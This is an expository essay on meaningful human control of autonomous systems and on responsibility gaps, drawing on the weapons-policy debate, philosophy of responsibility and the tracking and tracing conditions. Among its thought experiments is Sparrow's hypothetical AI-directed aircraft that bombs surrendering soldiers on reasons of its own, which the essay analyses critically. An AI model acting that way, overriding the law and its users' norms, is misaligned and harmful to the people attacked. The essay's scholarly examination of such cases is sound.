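# Meaningful human control and responsibility for what technology does

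## What meaningful human control means and where the phrase comes from

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough understanding of an autonomous system, and enough timely influence over it, to be fairly held responsible for what it does. The phrase entered the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013 and has since spread to discussions of cars, medicine, hiring and public administration.

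The usual illustration is a person in a room who presses a button each time a light bulb comes on, which fires a weapon. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, gives a short version in which the person has no other information. Horowitz and Scharre conclude in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that human control over the weapon is still "far from meaningful", even though a human has fired it.

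Horowitz and Scharre compare this person with a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too distant to see. The pilot also presses a button based on what sensors and computers report, may have only seconds to do it, and leaves the missile's own computer to find the target. They nevertheless count this as meaningful control, because the pilot combines the readings with other knowledge of the weapon, the likely targets and the situation, and judges whether this particular shot is lawful. A few seconds may leave little time for such judgment, but the comparison still shows that the pilot, unlike the person with the light bulb, could have a reason not to fire.

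In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that meaningful control takes more than being present or having causal influence. A person whose button is disconnected from the weapon is merely present, while a person whose press is needed for every shot has causal influence. But a person may be able to affect one part of a process and not the parts that matter more morally. Even someone whose deliberate acts make a real difference may lack the psychological capacity to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do.

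### Autonomy, the loop and oversight

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, selects and carries out some actions without a person deciding each one. It doesn't need understanding or free will, although some official definitions have required something close to them. The UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for weapons capable of "understanding higher level intent and direction". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, object that no existing or foreseeable weapon meets that standard, so adopting it would postpone the whole subject indefinitely. The US Department of Defense requires only that a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Several missile defence systems already can, and arguably so can a landmine. The American definition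 covers harmless machines as well as worrying ones, but it identifies the point at which a person stops deciding, which is what matters for control.

Writers on automation describe a person's role by its relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, selects and acts. A person in the loop approves each action. A person on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a person out of the loop does neither while the system runs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find this spatial picture unhelpful and replace it with a causal one. They treat the person in the loop as a gate, because the process produces no output without that person's contribution. The person on the loop is a switch, able to stop or change a process that otherwise runs by default. If the person falls asleep, a process with a gate produces nothing, while a process with a switch keeps running.

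The human's role can differ from one function to the next within a single machine. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The driver can't influence emergency braking as it happens, but would have some influence in advance if the car had a setting for the brakes' sensitivity. Calling the whole car "human in the loop" is therefore close to meaningless.

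A person's position in or on the loop also doesn't show how much they control. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries in 2015 with defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or planes without a person pressing a button for each target. The crews set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and watch so they can switch it off. Horowitz and Scharre accept this as meaningful control, so a person on the loop can have more control than the person with the light bulb, who is fully in it.

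Human oversight is the task of monitoring a system and stopping, correcting or overriding it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes the common understanding of it as supervision by at least one natural person who typically has authority to influence the system's operations or effects. Formal authority and a dashboard are not enough for meaningful control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a stricter standard from earlier work, under which an overseer is effective only with causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer who has all four comes close to meaningful control.

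Control is also broader than oversight, because people can exercise it before a system runs. Article 36's memorandum describes sensor-fused weapons, munitions that search an area for a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first object that matches. The commander cannot correct the weapon after launch, but can limit it beforehand to a small area and a short time, and so know roughly what else it might find there.

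### What "responsible" can mean

The same memorandum points out that tractors, lorries and school buses have engines too. Suppose the bulb in the room lights up because a sensor has matched the heat of a school bus, and people are killed. Asking who is responsible for the deaths raises several different questions. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate them in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

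Causal responsibility belongs to anything that helped cause the event, even if it was not the main cause, so both the press of the button and the sensor's mistake have it. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The operator's task was to press the button, and somebody else presumably had a duty to test the sensor on buses. Legal responsibility falls on whoever can be sanctioned under the law, perhaps the state or the manufacturer. Moral responsibility concerns whose act it was and who deserves blame for it. The operator is a poor candidate because they did not know about the sensor's mistake. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks. They deny that it can have duties, be legally liable or deserve blame, on the grounds that no legal system treats it as a person and that it cannot choose to act differently.

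These kinds of responsibility overlap but are not the same. Causing a harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. *What's my role?* (2024) observes that a party can bear vicarious responsibility without having causally contributed to the harm, as when an employer owes compensation for an employee's careless driving. This does not quite fit with Porter and colleagues' view that causation is a condition of legal liability, and vicarious liability seems to be an exception to their stricter account.

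Liability is exposure to a legal consequence, such as paying compensation, obeying a court order or being punished. Accountability is the process of assigning responsibility or liability to particular people after the event. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, add that the prospect of being held accountable guides how those people behave beforehand.

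### How Article 36 added "meaningful" to "control"

Calls for "human control" of weapons predate the phrase "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), finds the words "human control" in a 2012 US directive and a similar warning in a 2010 experts' statement. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". But his ministry's 2011 doctrine had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and held that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the law of war.

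Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) welcomed the minister's pledge but showed that it excluded little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, and so even a fully autonomous weapon could pass as being under human control. The organisation asked the government to commit instead to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and named some minimum requirements. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting each target and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. The person with the light bulb takes a positive action but lacks adequate information. A court could perhaps also hold that person accountable, but it would hardly be fair to do so.

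Article 36 (2016) derives the phrase "meaningful human control" from two premises. The first is that hardly anyone accepts a machine applying force without any human control, and the second is that pressing a "fire" button in response to a computer's prompt, without awareness, is not control in a substantive sense. An adjective is therefore needed to mark the threshold. The organisation preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because it is less tied to context, and to "effective" or "sufficient" because it rests on a principle rather than on results. It also liked that the word suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. Its main aim, however, was to signal that states still had to work out what the word should mean.

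Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to resolve the matter while everyone means something different by it. Article 36 answers that any alternative adjective is just as vague until someone defines it, and UNIDIR notes that the law of war already relies on terms no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering". This answer is of little use to an engineer who has to build something, but it is a decent one for diplomats. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" is part of what drew states to it, and Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* reported the phrase as the main point of common ground at the first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014.

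Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote partly to meet the engineer's need. They proposed that a system must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and that its outcomes must trace back to a person who understood the system. They meant both conditions to cover self-driving cars as well as weapons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) cites discussions of convoys of automated trucks, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and the moderation of social media. It also gives the invented example of a hiring system that scores job applicants from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice in a recorded interview. The employer sets a pass mark and receives a list with no explanation of any score, and so, as in the light bulb example, acts on a signal without knowing the reason for it.

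Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, a unit that the law of war already recognises. UNIDIR noticed as early as 2014 that people were repeating the phrase without saying what humans should control. Civilian uses of technology seldom have a ready-made unit, so somebody has to decide whether the thing to control is a lane change or the whole journey, a single applicant's rejection or the pass mark that rejected hundreds.

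In public administration, the idea mostly goes by other names. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses meaningful control alongside the human intervention in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the human oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and the handling of exceptions in a court judgment on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. All of these rely on a person as the safeguard, so they raise the question that the campaign group Article 36 put to the British government: what must that person know and be able to do for the safeguard to be real?

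### Steering and blame

The phrase "meaningful human control" covers both whether people can steer a system and whether it is fair to hold them responsible for what it does. A ten-year-old who finds the remote control for a delivery robot may steer it with great skill, but if it knocks somebody over, few people would blame the child as they would an adult. A depot manager who sends the robot out knowing that its brakes are worn deserves the blame if it hits somebody, even though she cannot steer it once it is rolling downhill.

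The manager's case still depends on earlier control, since she could have kept the robot in the depot. Without such control, blame is hard to defend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal responsibility, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government could decree that the person with the light bulb is legally responsible for every shot. That would give people someone to blame, but courts might struggle to enforce the decree, and it would not make the next school bus any safer. If nobody else met the conditions for responsibility either, there would be what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

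A machine can be hard to control even when it is clear which commander is accountable for it. Horowitz and Scharre list controllability as a separate concern from accountability and moral responsibility, because a weapon might be lawful when it works properly but engage many wrong targets if it fails.

### Parties that do not operate the system

Other people connected the bulb to the sensor, decided that the operator would see nothing else, and wrote the rules on who is liable for mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore places oversight within layers of staff, management, organisations, regulators, professional associations and government. Parties that don't press the button can shape or check those layers.

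The phrase began in civil society, meaning organised groups outside government and business, such as campaigns, charities, unions, consumer bodies and associations of affected people. Academics have supplied definitions and conditions, and have sometimes applied pressure. In 2015, an open letter from AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Industry is in a more awkward position, because companies decide much of what an operator can know and do long before any accident, and many also run the systems whose safety they vouch for.

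Roff and Moyes doubt that designers will take on the task unprompted. They note that scientists do sometimes restrain themselves, as biologists did in the 1970s when they halted research on recombinant DNA because they feared its consequences. But the 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, and the conference that followed, did not end the development of nuclear weapons. Roff and Moyes conclude that it may be unreasonable to expect responsible innovation without an outside expectation of meaningful human control.

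People outside an organisation need information to hold it to their expectations. One contributor to *Maintaining Control Over AI*, a set of responses published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2021, recommends that organisations formally assess an algorithm's impact before using it in hiring, education or public services, and report publicly so that independent people can judge the assessment. The contributor cites American wiretapping law as a precedent. When Congress first authorised electronic surveillance for criminal investigations, it also required detailed annual reports on how well the technique worked, and fifty years later oversight committees and the public were still using those reports.

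## Whether autonomous systems leave gaps in responsibility

Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether autonomous systems create responsibility gaps. There would be such a gap if nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths in the light bulb example. Some philosophers would give up certain machines to avoid these gaps, others deny that any exist, and at least one would sometimes welcome them.

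### Machines that learn after they leave the factory

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the premise that we can justly hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it, which requires them to know the relevant facts and to be free to choose among alternatives. Ordinary practice with machines meets this condition. The manual describes what a machine will do, so the operator can predict the result of using it and accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine does something else, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down the house with a candle is at fault unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

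Sometimes neither the manufacturer nor the operator has control. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible, and society as a whole bears the loss. Such accidents were always possible, but he worries that learning machines will make them common.

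His second premise is that learning leaves makers and users with less knowledge and control. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and fix every error. An expert system, which draws conclusions from a store of explicit rules, may apply them in an order that its programmer did not foresee, but the programmer can still read and correct them. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test it and watch the output. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, can continue while the system is in use, so that even the test results go out of date. Such a system has to make errors in order to learn, so some of its errors are not defects that the maker failed to remove.

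One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will eventually become as short as possible, but could not have predicted or prevented this one. A human supervisor would not help much, because sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building involve too many variables for anyone to control in real time. Matthias thinks society will not do without such machines, so he concludes that we cannot justly hold anyone responsible for a growing class of harms.

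The first premise is hard to reject in general, but the argument needs a demanding version of it, in which people must be able to foresee the particular harm. The depot manager who ignored the robot's worn brakes is to blame even though she could not know whom it would hit. Matthias half concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), arguing that a properly trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable for the civilians it kills, as can a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. This narrows the gap considerably but does not close it, because some makers will have tested their system properly,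 warned the buyers and had good reason to think the risk worth taking.

In the Delft doctoral thesis *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, Kuilman (2025) concludes that facts about who caused what and who knew what are a poor guide to responsibility unless they are combined with explicit norms. Without such norms, it is unclear, for instance, whether a designer should be held responsible when a design invites, but does not force, a user to act badly.

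The second premise fits some systems better than others. Many developers now train a neural network and then fix its weights before release, so the product does not change until they update it. They still cannot predict every output, but they can test the same system that their customers will use. People can also limit what a system does without understanding how it works internally, as a commander does by confining a sensor-fused weapon to a small area. The claim that society will not do without learning machines is a guess about what citizens will accept. It is persuasive for Matthias's example of a program that looks for lung cancer in a rural area with no experienced pathologist, but less so for an office lift.

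### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a related argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly surrendering. The system has not malfunctioned. It has full knowledge of the situation and reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges, so Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial.

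Sparrow thinks it would be fair to put the programmers on trial only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle accepts the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

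The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, since armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells miss their targets. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that existed when he wrote. But the comparison treats autonomy as a kind of inaccuracy, whereas armies want autonomous weapons because they expect them to pick targets well. If the weapon does choose its targets, the officer's order influences the choice without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the result.

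The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that a machine's responsibility makes sense only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires real suffering, the kind that would make us feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like this would count morally as a person. It would then be one of our soldiers, so sending it to war would no longer spare them.

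Sparrow needs one more premise to conclude that using such weapons is wrong. He holds that in a just war somebody must be able to bear responsibility for each death, partly as a minimum of respect for the enemy and partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents in war will sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically do so.

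The argument depends on a weapon that is autonomous enough to relieve the officer of responsibility, but not enough to bear any itself. Sparrow defends this possibility by comparing the weapon to child soldiers, who make real decisions that their commanders do not control, yet are too young to answer for them. The comparison is good, but it also suggests a reply. Recruiting children under fifteen is itself a war crime, so a commander who sends them into battle is still to blame even if he could not have known whom they would shoot. We could likewise hold an officer responsible for deploying the weapon without claiming that the officer chose the victims. Sparrow would presumably answer that the victims' relatives still don't know why these particular people died.

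Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that the military chain of command can distribute responsibility among its members. This works best if each rank has clear duties concerning the weapon, such as testing it or deciding where it may fly, because without such duties an army would have a chain of command and still not know who was responsible.

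Sparrow grants that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expects the growing speed of combat and the vulnerability of radio links to push armies away from this requirement. Even where it survives, a pilot may approve an attack because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile. If the computer is wrong, the pilot is in the same position as a person who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on.

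### Four gaps in one hospital

Matthias and Sparrow both worry mainly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this problem the culpability gap, and they add gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. An invented case shows how these gaps can occur separately. A public hospital buys a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A woman arrives with jaw pain and nausea, the program puts her near the bottom of the list, and she dies of a heart attack in the waiting room.

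Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it depends on what a person intended, knew or could control. The nurse followed the program's ranking, the supplier had tested the program and published its error rate, and the hospital had checked the tests. If they all took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, which would leave a culpability gap. But if an inquiry then found an email in which a manager dismissed a warning that the program underrated heart attacks in women, the manager would be to blame and there would no longer be a gap.

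The woman's husband asks the nurse why his wife had to wait, and the nurse cannot tell him. Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people, who may want to understand without accusing anyone. Finding the guilty manager does not help the nurse explain the ranking. The supplier might therefore have the program show which symptoms counted most, so that the nurse can at least tell the husband that it gave almost no weight to jaw pain.

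A local health committee now wants to know who settled on that weight, and why. Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their conduct to a public forum that can question and judge them. At this hospital, the staff who met patients used to exercise judgment, but much of that judgment has moved to data analysts at the supplier, whose contract lets them keep their methods confidential. So the hospital's director can show the committee the new display but cannot justify the policy behind it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the same shift in government offices, citing Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

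Even if the supplier opens its files, its engineers may still believe that their job is to shorten the average wait and that somebody else looks out for unusual patients. While they believe this, the next patient with jaw pain is in danger, however well the hospital has dealt with the last one. This would be a gap in active responsibility, the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared values. People can fail in this duty because they don't see it as theirs. They can also recognize it but lack the training or motivation to carry it out, or give in to pressure from their superiors.

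Engineers may fulfil their active responsibility completely, and a patient may still die from an error that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and tolerable. They also doubt that making programs easier to explain would be enough, since months later an expert might reconstruct an error that no nurse could have spotted at the time.

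The scheme stretches the term "responsibility gap" quite far. Secretive contractors and incurious engineers are familiar problems, and a hospital could have both with a paper ranking system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves argue that bureaucracies can create gaps without any learning machine. But such a broad definition makes it harder to tell how much of the trouble comes from autonomy, which was Matthias's question.

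### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are no one's fault, so no blame is missing in those cases. When blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine. The woman's death in the hospital would then be either a misfortune or the fault of someone like the manager. This seems right for most machines that exist. It is harder to accept for Sparrow's aircraft, which does something that looks like murder even if everyone behind it took every care, though this is partly because Sparrow stipulates that the machine has reasons of its own. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a control gap, meaning that a machine's risk exceeds a morally acceptable level.

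Somebody then has to decide what rate of failure is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci press this point against the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare autonomous systems to bridges. Society accepts that a bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of autonomous systems, provided that the failure rate is as low as technology allows and that no individual bears an unfair share of the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI. They also fear that engineers would end up setting the standard by which others judge them. Courts used to rely on doctors' opinions in much this way in medical negligence cases, but have been moving away from it.

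Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies the gap for a different reason. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can include new technological entities. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists him with other sceptics, including Himmelreich, who has written on autonomous weapons, and List, who suggests that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. People did learn to demand apologies and compensation from companies, but a company contains people who can understand a complaint and feel ashamed of what they did. Our practices may be flexible enough to let us blame the ranking program, but it is hard to see what the widower would gain from it.

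Peter Königs takes a middle position. He asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more clearly when such gaps occur, and argues that even if they do occur, they need not be a problem. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne argues that this is incoherent, because a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne may be right about the words, but Königs could give up the word "gap" and still ask what we lose when nobody is responsible for a harm.

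Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons why gaps in responsibility matter. People who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people who are wronged have no one to direct their anger at. Insurance or a public fund could compensate victims without identifying a culprit. The effect on carefulness matters more, but it is a claim about how people behave and needs evidence. For example, a supplier that loses contracts after every accident may be careful even if nobody blames it.

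Some of the disagreement may come from the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes splitting it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Separating knowledge from control is useful in practice. A hospital needs better records if it cannot find out who ignored a warning, but if nobody had the authority to switch off the program, it needs to give somebody that authority.

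Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Suppose a doctor has one intensive care bed and two patients who need it equally. One patient must go without, and the doctor may be troubled by the choice for years. People sometimes cope with such choices by pretending they were not tragic, or by handing the decision to somebody else, who is then troubled by it instead. Danaher thinks that delegating to a machine does less harm, because the machine does not suffer from having chosen. But we get this benefit only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the choice afterwards.

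This argument is humane, but it applies to fewer cases than one might hope. Someone must still decide how the machine will choose between patients, and that person may feel the burden instead, though perhaps less sharply than a doctor at the bedside. A hospital that finds responsibility gaps convenient might also describe an ordinary bed shortage, caused by its own budget, as a tragic choice. And sparing the doctor blame does not justify refusing the families an explanation, so the argument supports at most a gap in culpability.

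People can also take responsibility for something that was not their fault. If a dog that has never shown any aggression bites the neighbour's dog, its owner may apologise, pay the vet and keep it on a lead from then on. We would think worse of an owner who merely pointed out that the bite was unforeseeable. *Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (Conradie and Nagel, 2025) is about this idea. Even if the inquiry found nobody at fault, the hospital director could go to the husband, take responsibility for his wife's death and promise to change how the department uses the program. The husband would then have a person to deal with. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on people volunteering. A company can announce that it takes full responsibility and do nothing more, and a senior person may pressure a junior one to take responsibility instead.

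### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci show how automated driving adds to the problem. A car may have a driver, a manufacturer, a supplier of digital systems and a separate machine-learning developer, and it may learn from data that other drivers produced. Public agencies set the technical standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

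Matthias's manufacturer cannot know what the lift will do. In a problem of many hands, each person may fully understand their own part, and the harm comes from the combination. In the hospital, an analyst might have left rare symptoms out of the data, a purchasing officer might have accepted a test that included too few women, and the nurse might have doubted the ranking but not challenged it. Perhaps none of these lapses alone would have killed the patient.

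It does not follow that each person bears only a little responsibility. An officer who approves a bad test is not less at fault because an analyst was also careless. The hospital may have many responsible people, and the difficulty is finding out what each of them did and getting any of them to see the death as their concern. *Find the Gap* similarly argues that people inside autonomous systems rarely have roles in which they must answer to those the system may harm, and the analyst in this case, for example, will probably never meet the husband.

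Madeleine Clare Elish, in a 2019 article of that name, describes a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and its makers. This is the opposite error to a responsibility gap, because someone is blamed who should not be, or should be blamed less. A gap may even encourage this error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci repeat Danaher's earlier warning that people who find no proper target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

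One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it showed that the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. This was operator error in a narrow sense, but other people had designed the panel and the training. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling, yet the reactor's manufacturer had not clearly warned other plants.

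Blaming the operators at Three Mile Island seemed natural because they had their hands on the controls. The hospital could put its nurses in the same position by asking them to confirm every ranking with a click. It could then attach a nurse's name to each decision, but the nurses would know no more about the patients than before.

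## Tracking and tracing as conditions of control

A nurse who confirms every ranking with a click takes part in the process but has little control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to say what is missing in such cases. They start with the older question of when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them, and extend the answer to people who act through machines.

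### Guidance control

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary physical causes. Compatibilists think they can. Anyone who thinks responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes may conclude that handing a decision to a machine always removes responsibility for that decision. A compatibilist can ask what kind of causal process supports responsibility, and whether a machine could be part of such a process.

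Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven choose the compatibilist theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action only if they had "guidance control" over it. Every decision comes from some mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation. Guidance control requires that this mechanism respond to reasons and be the person's own.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, gives a precise form of the test for responding to reasons. The mechanism must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, and must cause the person to act on some of them in some circumstances. The second requirement is weaker because people who see what they ought to do but don't do it are usually still to blame. Someone with severe agoraphobia is different, because they may recognise every reason to go out and help a person in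 the street but find it extremely difficult to leave the house. The test concerns how the mechanism is disposed to work, so the person need not be able to bring about the other circumstances, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody is in a position to drop it.

People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may therefore react to them morally, and they must have suitable evidence for both beliefs. For example, if you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you know that the result is random and that you chose to rely on it, so you cannot blame the coin afterwards. A brainwashed person may deliberate sensibly, but somebody else implanted that way of deliberating.

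In the coin example, a person already uses a device to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea by drawing on philosophers who hold that the mind extends beyond the brain into the tools people use. If a weapon, its sensors and its operators together form the mechanism through which a commander acts, we can ask whether the whole arrangement responds to reasons and whether anybody has made it their own. This approach can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe that a drone is literally part of a commander's mind. When a person acts alone, the same person recognises a reason and acts on it. A larger system can divide these roles, so that a sensor picks up the fact, an analyst knows why it matters, and somebody else has the only switch.

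### Tracking

Tracking is the requirement to respond to reasons, applied to such a system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that it "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and machinery separate people from the effects. The system must behave differently when those reasons are different, but it doesn't have to understand morality.

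The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which he developed partly to deal with beliefs that are true and justified but only luckily so. Suppose you are watching Federer beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final. You fetch a coffee, come back to see Federer serving for the match, and switch off the television, certain that he has won. In fact rain stopped play while you were in the kitchen, and the BBC was showing last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. Play then resumes and Federer wins. You were right, and had good grounds, but you did not know it. For Nozick, a person S knows a proposition P only if:

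1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. if P were false, S would not believe P;
4. if P were true, S would believe P.

You fail the third condition because you would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost. The third and fourth conditions are counterfactual, which means they concern what would happen in situations that may never arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply them to the methods people use to find things out. A commander might rely on a drone's sensors to learn whether children are at a target. The sensors track this fact if they would indicate children when children were there, and not otherwise.

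The system's behaviour must also depend on what people have reason to do, given the facts. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons change, and the system's behaviour should be able to change with them. A drone that recognised children perfectly and fired anyway would fail this requirement even though it tracked the facts.

Whether a device tracks the facts can depend on who uses it. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high is good enough for a crew who know about the error, but it misleads a new crew who don't.

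Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an example from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. A program trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies labels new photographs correctly, but it does so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not. It labels a husky in the snow as a wolf, and would presumably label a wolf on grass as a husky. To track the difference between the animals, the program would have to label both correctly against a great variety of backgrounds.

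More testing on similar photographs would not expose the fault, because the wolves in those photographs also appear with snow. A tester has to think of including a photograph of a husky in snow. The sensor-fused weapon that mistakes a school bus for a tank has much the same defect, since the only hot engines on most test ranges probably belong to tanks.

Designers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

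### Tracing

Tracing extends the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. A drunk driver, for example, may be too incapacitated to control the car when he crashes, but he chose to drink knowing he would be driving, and his responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

With autonomous systems, the trace may run through many people and several pieces of software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an airliner's collision avoidance system, which steers the aircraft away from another that has come dangerously close. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, and sometimes they should, for instance when the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs. Suppose a pilot discovers in an emergency that the cockpit does not allow the right manoeuvre.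 By then it is too late to fix the problem, but the pilot had an earlier duty to check, or have somebody else check, whether the system would allow pilots to do what they ought to do. If the pilot neglected this duty, responsibility for the collision traces back to that neglect.

No pilot can inspect everything, so pilots rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. No one can have a duty to do what a designer has made impossible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore argue that designers and producers must build systems that users can check without undue difficulty. If they don't, they cannot complain afterwards that the user failed to check, and responsibility shifts to them. This probably does not oblige them to publish their code. The pilot needs to know what the system will do if the other aircraft climbs, and can learn this from manuals, simulators and training. The hospital whose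 supplier kept its methods confidential would have a stronger complaint, because its staff could not even find out which symptoms counted.

The tracing condition requires a system's actions to be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and their own role.

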